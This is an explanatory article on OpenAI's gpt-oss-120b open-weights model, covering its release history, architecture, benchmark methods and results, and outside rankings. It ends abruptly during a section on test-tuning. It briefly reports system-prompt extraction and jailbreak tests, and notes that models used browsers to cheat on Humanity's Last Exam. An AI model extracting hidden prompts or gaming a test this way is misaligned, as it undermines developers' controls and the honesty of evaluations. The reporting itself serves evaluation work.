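# OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: the August 2025 open-weights release and its benchmark results

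## What OpenAI released and what the tests measure

gpt-oss-120b is a large language model that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025 along with a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download either model and run it on their own hardware, something OpenAI had not allowed with a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Both models handle text only. Both are also reasoning models, which means that before answering they write out a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate working that the user can read.

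The download consists mainly of weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), also lists a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), and reference code for running the models. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the training code.

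The models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI says on its help page that people may use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they follow a separate usage policy. It also says there that it does not offer the models in ChatGPT or through its paid interface for developers. Users therefore either run the models themselves or pay an inference provider, a company that hosts a model and sells access to it.

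### Open weights and open source

gpt-oss is an open-weights release, although "oss" usually stands for open-source software. With open weights, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code behind them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as also requiring the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

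gpt-oss does not come close on the data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, describes a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge and a cutoff of June 2024. Nobody could rebuild the model from that. And some critics find even the Initiative's definition too lenient. The security specialist Bruce Schneier is one of them: Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that it lets developers keep their training data secret, when for a neural network the training data is in effect the source code.

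OpenAI mostly writes "open-weight", but its launch-day policy statement, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), places gpt-oss in a history of "open source models".

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In early 2019 OpenAI had a model, GPT-2, that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for things like phishing emails, so it published the model in stages, starting with the smallest version. According to OpenAI's six-month review, it released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November, and The Next Web reported it that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

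A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers. Customers could send it text and receive text back through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, but they could not have the weights. OpenAI (2020) explained that selling access paid for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that a company can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model. It cannot recall weights once people have copied them. As an example of stopping misuse, OpenAI (2024) said in a comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have monitored their use.

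The claim "first since GPT-2" holds only for language models. Between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, OpenAI also released open weights for CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weights reasoning model with a reputation for high performance at low cost. On 31 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users of the forum Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also said not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority. Two months later Altman announced a planned release, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Brad Lightcap,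 the chief operating officer, explaining that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models (train them further for a special task), run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

In its policy statement at the launch, OpenAI added a political argument, writing of building AI around the world on "US-led rails" and describing widely used models as a form of soft power. It also pointed to governments whose rules forbid sending data abroad. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, also saw the release as a response to open competitors. The timing supports that reading, because OpenAI had acknowledged the benefits of local use in its 2024 comment to NTIA but went another year without releasing a language model that offered them.

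The release also revealed few of OpenAI's secrets, and whatever is special about its best proprietary models stayed private. Goldman cites Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who noted that OpenAI had built the released models from publicly known components.

OpenAI could not recall the weights after publishing them, so it first tested whether a hostile actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the findings contributed to the decision to release.

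### How the model works

gpt-oss-120b is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it produces text one token at a time. Inside the model each token is a list of 2,880 numbers, which passes through 36 layers in turn. Every layer first applies attention, a step that mixes in information from earlier tokens. In half of the layers attention covers the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens. In the other half it covers only the most recent 128, which saves a good deal of computation.

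The second step in each layer is the mixture of experts. An ordinary transformer would send the token through one large sub-network here. gpt-oss-120b has 128 smaller ones side by side, the "experts", and uses four of them. A component called the router computes a score s for each expert from the token's current numbers, and the layer keeps the four experts with the highest scores. It converts those four scores into weights that add up to one:

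w_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over the four chosen experts)

Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up the four outputs in proportion to these weights. The other 124 experts do nothing for this token, though the next token may well go to some of them. (Goldman's article has 12 active experts out of 64; OpenAI's announcement and model card both give 4 out of 128.)

OpenAI puts the total at 116.8 billion parameters, of which 114.7 billion are in the mixture-of-experts steps. Each token uses four of the 128 experts, or one in 32, so about 3.6 billion of those parameters are active. Attention adds just under 1 billion, and the final step, which turns the result into a prediction of the next token, adds about 0.6 billion. That makes 5.1 billion active parameters, or 4.4% of the total. The model needs roughly as much computation per token as a 5-billion-parameter model, but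 as much memory as a 117-billion-parameter one, because the next token might use any of the experts.

OpenAI dealt with the memory by quantization, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter. For the experts OpenAI used a format called MXFP4, which takes 4.25: four bits for each number, plus an eight-bit scaling factor that 32 numbers share. The attention, router and embedding parameters stayed at 16 bits, as SemiAnalysis lists in its specifications of the model. The sum is then short:

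- 114.7 billion parameters × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 60.9 billion bytes
- 2.1 billion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 4.2 billion bytes

Together that is about 65.2 billion bytes, or about 61 GiB (one GiB is 2^30 bytes, some 7% more than a billion). OpenAI gives the download size as 60.8 GiB. The model fits on a single data-centre graphics chip, or GPU, with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits throughout, it would take 234 billion bytes and need three such GPUs. The memory must also hold the numbers that the attention step stores for every token of the conversation so far. With the dimensions in the model card and 16 bits per number, these would take a little under 5 billion bytes for a conversation of the maximum length, so one such conversation still fits.

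gpt-oss-20b follows the same plan with 24 layers and 32 experts in each. It has 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and runs in 16 GB, which puts it within reach of a good laptop.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to a thousand chips running for almost three months. The model first learned to predict text. OpenAI then trained it to reason and use tools, with techniques similar to those behind its closed model o3. These included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In this second phase, the model also learned to work at three levels of reasoning effort: low, medium and high. The user picks one with a short line in the instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", and a higher setting makes the chain of thought longer on average. The weights are the same at every setting, so a score for gpt-oss-120b is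 hard to interpret without knowing which effort level was used.

### How the tests turn answers into scores

OpenAI reports its benchmark results as pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right in one attempt. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers often have it try each problem several times and average the results. If it solves a problem in six runs out of eight, that problem scores 0.75. Pass@8, a more generous measure, would count the problem as solved because at least one of the eight attempts succeeded.

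A score "with tools" means the model could use aids such as a Python interpreter, a terminal or a browser during the test. This can change what the test measures. For example, a contestant in a mathematics competition has to find an argument that covers every case, but a model with Python can sometimes write a program to check them all.

Third, contamination can inflate any score. A model is contaminated if its training data included test questions or close copies of them, in which case it may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. An open-weights release does not include the training data, so outsiders cannot check for contamination directly and have to rely on indirect evidence such as dates.

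The **American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)** is a competition for strong secondary-school students in the United States. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Only the final answer is marked, with no credit for working. There are two papers a year, so "AIME 2025" means 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little.

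The 2024 papers and their solutions were online before the model's cutoff of June 2024. Students sat the 2025 papers in February 2025, so that year is the safer test, although competition problems sometimes resemble older ones.

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. Because there is no single correct reply, physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and assigned points to them. Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance might earn points, and recommending a dangerous dose would lose some. Another language model judges which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available, averaged over all the conversations.

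Suppose a conversation has two desirable criteria, worth 10 and 5 points, and an undesirable one worth minus 5. A reply that meets the 10-point criterion and the undesirable one earns 5 of 15 possible points, or 33%. A HealthBench score of 50% therefore means that replies earned half of the possible points on average, not that half of them were right. A good average can also hide bad replies in emergencies. According to the survey, the worst-case performance of leading models was a third lower. OpenAI also reports two subsets, "Hard", with 1,000 of the more difficult conversations, and "Consensus", which several physicians validated.

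**Codeforces Elo.** Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests. A contestant submits a program, the site runs it on a set of test cases, and in the usual format the program has to pass all of them. The site gives contestants ratings on a scale of the Elo type, which comes from chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1/(1+10^((Rb−Ra)/400))

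When two ratings are equal, E is 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 points to 0.91, or ten wins for every loss. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so someone rated 2,400 is not twice as good as someone rated 1,200. After each contest, people who did better than the formula predicted gain points and the others lose them.

A model in a laboratory has no contest history, so testers have to estimate its rating. They commonly treat each problem as an opponent. Codeforces rates problems for difficulty on the same scale as players, and the tester looks for the rating at which the formula predicts the number of problems the model solved. If a test has ten problems rated 2,000 and ten rated 2,400, a player rated 2,400 should solve about nine of the first group and five of the second, so a model that solves 14 of the 20 has an estimated rating close to 2,400.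 The result also depends on choices such as how many submissions the model may make per problem. OpenAI's model card gives ratings without describing the conversion, so it is risky to compare them with another laboratory's ratings or with those of people who competed under a time limit.

OpenAI says it used a "held-out split" of Codeforces problems, a set it kept apart for testing. This is a real precaution against contamination, although the problems are public and people discuss their solutions on many other sites.

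## What OpenAI's own tests reported

OpenAI published its results on launch day, briefly in the announcement and in full in the model card. The model card tests ran both gpt-oss models at high reasoning effort with their default system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and reported pass@1. OpenAI compared them with three of its own closed reasoning models: o3, the smaller and cheaper o4-mini, and o4-mini's predecessor, o3-mini. The health charts add two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The only models from other companies in the card are a few Chinese open models, which appear in the biological risk tests.

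OpenAI has advantages in testing its own model. It knows what it trained the model on, so it could keep the Codeforces test problems separate from the training data. It also knows the exact message format that gpt-oss needs to perform at its best, and it can set tasks that outsiders cannot, such as reproducing code changes from its private repositories. Its scores are therefore a fair guide to what the model can do when experts run it. But users cannot learn from them how well a particular inference provider has set the model up, or how gpt-oss-120b compares with models that OpenAI left out. OpenAI also had an interest in good results, and it chose the tests, the settings and the models for comparison. Because the weights are public, outsiders can rerun the public tests.

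### gpt-oss-120b against o4-mini

In the announcement OpenAI claimed "near-parity" with o4-mini on core reasoning tests, which makes o4-mini the obvious yardstick. Five of the tests need a short introduction:

- GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from college-level exams in many subjects.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields. Even o3, with tools, got only a quarter of them right.
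- In SWE-bench Verified the model receives a code repository and the description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Tests that the model cannot see then check the fix. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 did not run reliably on its systems.
- In Tau-Bench Retail the model acts as a shop's customer service agent and handles requests by calling functions, while another language model plays the customer.

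All scores below are for high effort and, except for Codeforces, are percentages. A plus sign means gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | Difference | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, with tools | 96.6 | 98.7 | −2.1 | 95.2 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 97.9 | 99.5 | −1.6 | 98.4 |
| Codeforces Elo, with tools | 2622 | 2719 | −97 | 2706 |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 80.1 | 81.4 | −1.3 | 83.3 |
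| MMLU | 90.0 | 93.0 | −3.0 | 93.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.4 | 68.1 | −5.7 | 69.1 |
| HLE, with tools | 19.0 | 17.7 | +1.3 | 24.9 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 67.8 | 65.6 | +2.2 | 70.4 |
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 50.1 | +7.5 | 59.8 |
| HealthBench Hard | 30.0 | 17.5 | +12.5 | 31.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 90.0 | 91.8 | −1.8 | 92.8 |

Several of these gaps are tiny. On AIME, gpt-oss-120b was about two thirds of a problem behind on the 2024 papers and half a problem behind on the 2025 ones. With a Python interpreter, all these models solve nearly every AIME problem, and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, at 98.7%, so the test is of little use for ranking them. The 1.3-point gap on GPQA Diamond is fewer than three of its 198 questions.

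The Codeforces gap is more meaningful. With the Elo formula, a player 97 points below an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1/(1+10^(97/400)) ≈ 0.36

so o4-mini would come out ahead about 64 times in 100. That is a modest deficit, but not a tie.

The largest deficit in the table is 5.7 points in software engineering, or about 27 of the 477 tasks. Part of it may come from a difference in how much text each model can take in. When OpenAI launched the closed models in April, it reported in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) that it ran SWE-bench with room for 256,000 tokens, which raised o4-mini's solve rate by about 3%. gpt-oss-120b can handle only about half as many tokens. OpenAI also tested o3 and o4-mini with an internal scaffold, the software through which a model edits files and runs code. It does not specify in the card whether gpt-oss had the same one.

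gpt-oss-120b's coding performance looks worse on Aider Polyglot, a set of code-editing exercises in several programming languages, where it scored 44.4%. OpenAI printed no o4-mini score beside that result, but two days later its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed o4-mini at 58.2%. The two runs may have required edits in different formats, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 14 points. The gap was smaller on tasks closer to AI research. gpt-oss-120b came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's staff, although o3 and o4-mini were still the best models across that group of tests.

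The two leads outside health are not very solid either. The o4-mini score on HLE is the same 17.7% that AI News reported in April, and OpenAI has since noted that its April results came from an earlier version of the exam, so the two models may have answered slightly different questions. Without tools they are nearly level, at 14.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 14.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI had also warned in April that the simulated customers in Tau-Bench Retail are prone to errors, and that a better model in the customer's role follows its instructions more closely. The 2.2-point lead on that test could easily come from differences in how the simulated customers behaved.

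gpt-oss-120b is weaker in languages other than English. OpenAI tested it on a version of MMLU that professionals had translated into 14 languages, and it averaged 81.3%, compared with 85.2% for o4-mini. The gap was 2.1 points in Spanish, 8.4 in Yoruba and 9.0 in Swahili. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained the model mostly on English text.

### Health

On HealthBench, however, gpt-oss-120b earned 57.6% of the available points, well above o4-mini's 50.1% and close to o3's 59.8%. On the Hard subset it scored 30.0%, compared with 17.5% for o4-mini and 31.6% for o3. Reasoning effort doesn't explain its lead over o4-mini, since gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% even at low effort, more than o4-mini did at high effort.

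The exception is the Consensus subset, where gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0%, behind o4-mini (91.8%), o3 (92.8%) and even o3-mini (91.1%). These differences are small, and the subset does not separate models well. GPT-4o reached 88.7% on it despite scoring zero on the Hard conversations. But the subset covers the points on which doctors agree most, so the headline score alone is not enough for someone building a medical product.

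OpenAI designed HealthBench, and its model card says only that the problems used in the later stage of training came from "coding, math, science, and more". Outsiders cannot tell from this whether OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on health conversations with similar grading criteria. Such training would help the models more on this test than in a clinic. OpenAI also says the models do not replace a medical professional.

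### Where the announcement and the model card disagree

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on Codeforces, MMLU, HLE and Tau-Bench, and does "even better" than o4-mini on HealthBench and on AIME 2024 and 2025. The card's figures support this for HLE, Tau-Bench and the main HealthBench score, but show o4-mini ahead on AIME, Codeforces and MMLU. OpenAI's product page, *Open models*, has the same AIME and MMLU scores as the card. Analytics India Magazine repeated the announcement's claims almost word for word.

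OpenAI may have been referring to AIME scores without tools, which would explain half of the claim. On AIME 2025, the two models tied without tools, with o4-mini at 92.7% and gpt-oss-120b at 92.5%. On AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8% without tools. The *o4 Mini* page on AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists OpenAI's own figure for o4-mini as 0.93, rounded. That puts gpt-oss-120b ahead by two or three points, or slightly less than one problem, but contamination is also more likely for the 2024 exam.

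gpt-oss-120b has a clear lead over o4-mini in both years only if its scores with tools (96.6% and 97.9%) are compared with o4-mini's scores without them (about 93% both times). That comparison would not be fair. In April, OpenAI had written of o4-mini's 99.5% with tools that such results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". Neither launch document explains the AIME claim, so any account of where it came from is a guess.

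The MMLU claim is better supported. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, o4-mini scores 90.3% at high effort, practically the same as gpt-oss-120b's 90.0%. The model card gives o4-mini 93.0%, although its scores for o3 and o3-mini are within 0.1 points of those in *simple-evals*. The difference may come from a different prompt, since OpenAI warns that such tests are "sensitive to prompting", or it may be a mistake. If 90.3% is the better figure, "matches" is fair for MMLU. It is not fair for Codeforces, where gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini by 97 points and no alternative figure is at hand.

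The announcement also overstates gpt-oss-20b's results. OpenAI wrote that the small model "matches or exceeds" o3-mini on the same tests, but in the model card it trails o3-mini on MMLU (85.3% against 87.0%) and Tau-Bench Retail (54.8% against 57.6%). It also trails on HLE when neither model has tools (10.9% against 13.4%).

The card also has small errors. The HealthBench Consensus score is 90.0% in a chart but 89.9% in a table, and a passage on SWE-bench puts o4-mini one point above o3, while the chart puts it one point below. Still, the card gives the scores with their settings, which makes it a better starting point than the announcement's wording for comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini.

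### What effort and tools add

The headline scores are for gpt-oss-120b at its slowest and most expensive. OpenAI also published results for the other settings, and some of them are far lower:

| Test | Tools | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces Elo | no | 1595 | 2205 | 2463 |
| Codeforces Elo | yes | 1653 | 2365 | 2622 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | no | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | yes | 72.9 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
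| HLE (%) | no | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| HLE (%) | yes | 9.1 | 11.3 | 19.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | no | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | yes | 68.1 | 73.5 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | – | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |

Without tools, raising the reasoning effort from low to high adds 868 points to the model's Codeforces Elo rating. By the Elo formula, the model at high effort would beat the low-effort version more than 99% of the time. Access to a terminal adds another 159 points at high effort but only 58 at low, presumably because the model needs to reason for a while before it can make good use of test runs.

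In mathematics, by contrast, Python helps more at low effort, where it raises the AIME 2025 score by 22.5 points, than at high effort, where it adds 5.4. This is perhaps because a program can do calculations that the model would otherwise work through in its chain of thought. The model scores about as well at medium effort with Python (91.6%) as at high effort without it (92.5%). On GPQA Diamond, tools add at most one point.

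The 4.1 points that tools add on HLE at high effort call for caution, because a model with a browser can sometimes find the answer to a test question online. In April, OpenAI said that when testing its closed models it blocked websites where it had seen them cheat. It also had another model check each attempt for suspicious pages, and counted an attempt as wrong if it found any. The gpt-oss card describes similar checks for the biology tests but not for HLE.

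The longer chains of thought at higher effort take more time and cost more money. OpenAI calls the returns "log-linear" on most tasks, meaning each doubling of the length adds roughly the same number of points. gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. Someone who saves money by running gpt-oss-120b at medium effort without Python should expect about 80% on AIME 2025 rather than the headline 97.9%.

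### Facts and system prompts

gpt-oss-120b knows rather few facts. OpenAI tested it without a browser on SimpleQA, about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and it got 16.8% right against o4-mini's 23.4%. It also rarely admitted ignorance. It gave a wrong answer to 78.2% of the questions, which leaves only 5% where it gave none. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, its hallucination rate (the share of questions it answered wrongly) was 49.1%, compared with 36.1% for o4-mini. OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models hold less knowledge of the world and tend to make up more, and that access to a browser reduces the problem.

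It is less clear how far gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini on PersonQA. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published when those models launched in April 2025, put o4-mini's hallucination rate at 48%, almost the same as gpt-oss-120b's. Both documents gave o4-mini's accuracy as 36%, so in the later test it seems to have declined more of the questions it could not answer. OpenAI does not explain the change. gpt-oss-120b still answered about half of the questions wrongly, which makes it too unreliable to use as a reference work without a way to look things up.

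Its other clear weakness is protecting the system prompt, where a company that builds a chatbot puts rules the model is supposed to follow even when a user asks for something else. In one test, users tried to make the model reveal the prompt's exact text. gpt-oss-120b kept it secret 83.2% of the time, against 99.3% for o4-mini. In another, the system prompt told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to trick it into writing the phrase. gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78.0% of cases and o4-mini in 91.7%. It did better at guarding a password in the system prompt, succeeding 96.5% of the time against o4-mini's 98.2%.

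This fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement, which said the gpt-oss models perform "comparably to our frontier models on internal safety benchmarks". The claim holds for refusing harmful requests. gpt-oss-120b resisted known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, about as well as o4-mini. On a harder set of realistic conversations, it produced unsafe content less often than o4-mini in nine of eleven categories. But OpenAI acknowledges in the card that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks through the system prompt than they are with o4-mini. It suggests that developers fine-tune the model against the attacks they encounter. The open weights allow this, but developers would have to do it themselves.

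## What outside testers measured

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on models from many developers, published *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) on 6 August, a day after the release. gpt-oss-120b scored 58 and gpt-oss-20b scored 48 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines the test results into one number. The larger model ranked above o3-mini but below o4-mini and o3. This ranking agrees with most of OpenAI's model card but is less favorable than the launch announcement.

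### The Intelligence Index in August 2025

The index is a weighted average of test scores. From the version history that Artificial Analysis keeps, one can work out what it covered at the time. It included GPQA Diamond, HLE and AIME 2025, which OpenAI had also used, and four other tests:

- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question.
- LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems from contest websites.
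- SciCode tests programming for scientific research.
- IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

Artificial Analysis added an eighth test, on reasoning over long documents, the same day it published the gpt-oss results, so the score of 58 may or may not include it.

Under the index's published method, every model gets the same prompts, without worked examples, and is scored by pass@1. Reasoning models may write as many tokens as their developer allows. On AIME 2025, each model tried every question ten times. The shared method makes the index better suited to comparing developers than figures that each laboratory produced in its own way. However, the index is an average of eight tests, and someone who wants a model for one purpose may care about only one of them.

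Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weights model. The American rival it discussed was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has slightly fewer total parameters but more than three times as many active ones (17 billion). The ranking also implies that gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Google's Gemma 3 models and the Nemotron models Nvidia had released by then. Some Chinese open models scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, but among models that fit on a single H100 chip, it was the best from any country.

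The model was also cheap to run. At high effort it wrote 21 million tokens to complete the index, a quarter of what o4-mini wrote and half of what o3 wrote. The median price among inference providers was $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini. Artificial Analysis described gpt-oss-120b as "close to 10x cheaper" than OpenAI's closed models. Per token, o4-mini cost about 7 times as much and o3 about 12 times as much. The difference in total cost was larger because gpt-oss-120b also wrote fewer tokens. Its output for the whole index would cost about $14 (21 × $0.69), while o4-mini's would cost about $370 (84 × $4.40), roughly 25 times as much.

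### Why 58 became 33, and later 4

In the spring of 2026 Artificial Analysis listed gpt-oss-120b at 33. The weights had not changed, but the firm had replaced many of its tests because the best models were getting nearly everything right on some of the old ones. Version 4.0 of its index, from January 2026, dropped AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench and added tests of office work, physics research problems, and factual knowledge combined with a willingness to admit ignorance. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 73 on the previous version and 50 or below on the new one. A 58 from 2025 and a 33 from 2026 are therefore on different scales and cannot be compared.

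The changes affected an area where gpt-oss-120b was strong. It solves nearly all AIME problems, but it recalls few facts and rarely declines to answer when it lacks the information, as OpenAI's own tests had found. Its ranking against other models could therefore also change with the tests.

The scale changed again in June 2026. Version 4.1 gave half of the weight to three tests in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as operating a computer terminal (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Only four of the eight tests from August 2025 remained, with a combined weight of 32%. By version 5.0, in October, none of the eight remained in its original form. The table shows how American open models fared on three versions.

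| Model | Version 4.0, early June 2026 | Version 4.1, July 2026 | Version 5, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.3 | 24 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 36.0 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.2 | 29 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.7 | 38 | 12 |
| Inkling | – | 41 | – |

Between June and July, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each lost nine or ten points, as one would expect from a harder set of tests. By late 2026, gpt-oss-120b had lost another 20 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra another 26, judging by the latter's score of 12 in Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*.

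The 4 in the last column comes from the model's own page on Artificial Analysis, which also lists 4 as the median for open models with 40 to 150 billion parameters. The page shows that gpt-oss-120b is no longer unusually brief. It wrote 72.4 million tokens on the new index, against a median of 63.8 million for that group, and took 6.4 minutes per task, against 4.5. It is still cheap, at $0.11 per task on version 4.3.2 in September 2026, when it scored 12. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b* puts Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 at 39 for $1.10 per task on its lowest setting and 51 for $5.86 on its highest.

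### Who took the American lead

gpt-oss-120b seems to have kept first place among American open models for about seven months. On 11 March 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, which scored 36 against 33 for gpt-oss-120b, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The two are almost the same size, at about 120 billion parameters, although Nemotron uses 12.7 billion active ones. Artificial Analysis also ran both on the same Nvidia chips, with long inputs and short outputs, and found that Nemotron processed 11% more text per chip. On the other hand, it wrote around 40% more tokens than gpt-oss-120b to complete the index.

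By the end of May, Google's Gemma 4 31B had passed both with a score of 39, despite having only about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Nvidia then regained the lead with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gave it a score of 48 on 31 May. Four days later, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) reported a score of 47.7 with the weights Nvidia recommends for everyday use, which store numbers with fewer bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra's release left gpt-oss-120b in fourth place among American open models.

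Nvidia's lead lasted about six weeks. On 15 July the American startup Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that also accepts images and audio. Inkling scored 41 on version 4.1 of the index, three points more than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put gpt-oss-120b at 24 on the same index.

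Amazon released Ergo, the newest contender, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) claims first place among American open-weights models on seven coding tests. It ran most of these tests itself, but for AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, it cites Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard. Ergo scores 70.0 there, and Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines, scores 45.6. However, EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo leads Inkling 2 Small by only four points on Agent Arena, another ranking of multi-step tasks, and that Inkling 2 Small is stronger in general chat. The evidence therefore supports Ergo's lead well in agent work and coding, but not in everything the Intelligence Index covers.

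### Same weights, different scores

Most people who use gpt-oss-120b do so through an inference provider, and in August 2025 it mattered a good deal which one they chose. Artificial Analysis had the model take AIME 2025 at high effort 32 times with each provider. Luck can shift a single run by a problem or two, but the median of 32 runs is much steadier. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, listed the first medians and the ones that Artificial Analysis published after several providers had made repairs:

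| Provider | First results (%) | By 20 August (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – |

The top figure, 93.3%, means 28 problems out of 30, and is practically the same as the 92.5% that OpenAI had reported without tools.

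Microsoft traced the problem on Azure to an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. That version ignored the reasoning effort customers requested and ran every request at medium. Customers would have received worse answers with no error message. The explanation fits very well with OpenAI's own score of 80.0% for medium effort without tools.

CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, which Willison thought helped explain its 36.7% score. By 15 August he had seen no explanation for Amazon's result. Amazon's later median of 80.0% is also what medium effort would produce, but that alone does not show that Amazon had the same fault.

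AIME is a simple case because the model receives a question and returns a number. Willison expected more trouble with tool calling, where the model has to request a calculation or a web search in exactly the format it learned in training. OpenAI has since published a test that providers can use to check their tool calling. For a low gpt-oss-120b score from the summer of 2025, it is therefore worth checking first which provider it came from.

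### Was the model tuned to the tests?

OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b to do well on famous public benchmarks, in which case its scores overstate how useful it is. Design for Online's *OpenAI* (2026), a directory entry for the model, copies Artificial Analysis's component scores, including 78.2% on GPQA Diamond and 18.5% on HLE. OpenAI had reported 80.1% and 14.9% without tools. The similar results suggest that OpenAI reported its scores honestly, but they cannot rule out tuning, because a model tuned to GPQA would do well on it no matter who ran the test. The useful evidence comes from tests that OpenAI could not have seen or had little reason to train for.

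Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law and finance, runs public benchmarks alongside its own. Vals AI's *GPT OSS 120B* gives these ranks, which do not show how far apart the scores were:

| Test | Rank of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| AIME | 13 of 88 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21 of 98 |
| GPQA | 31 of 91 |
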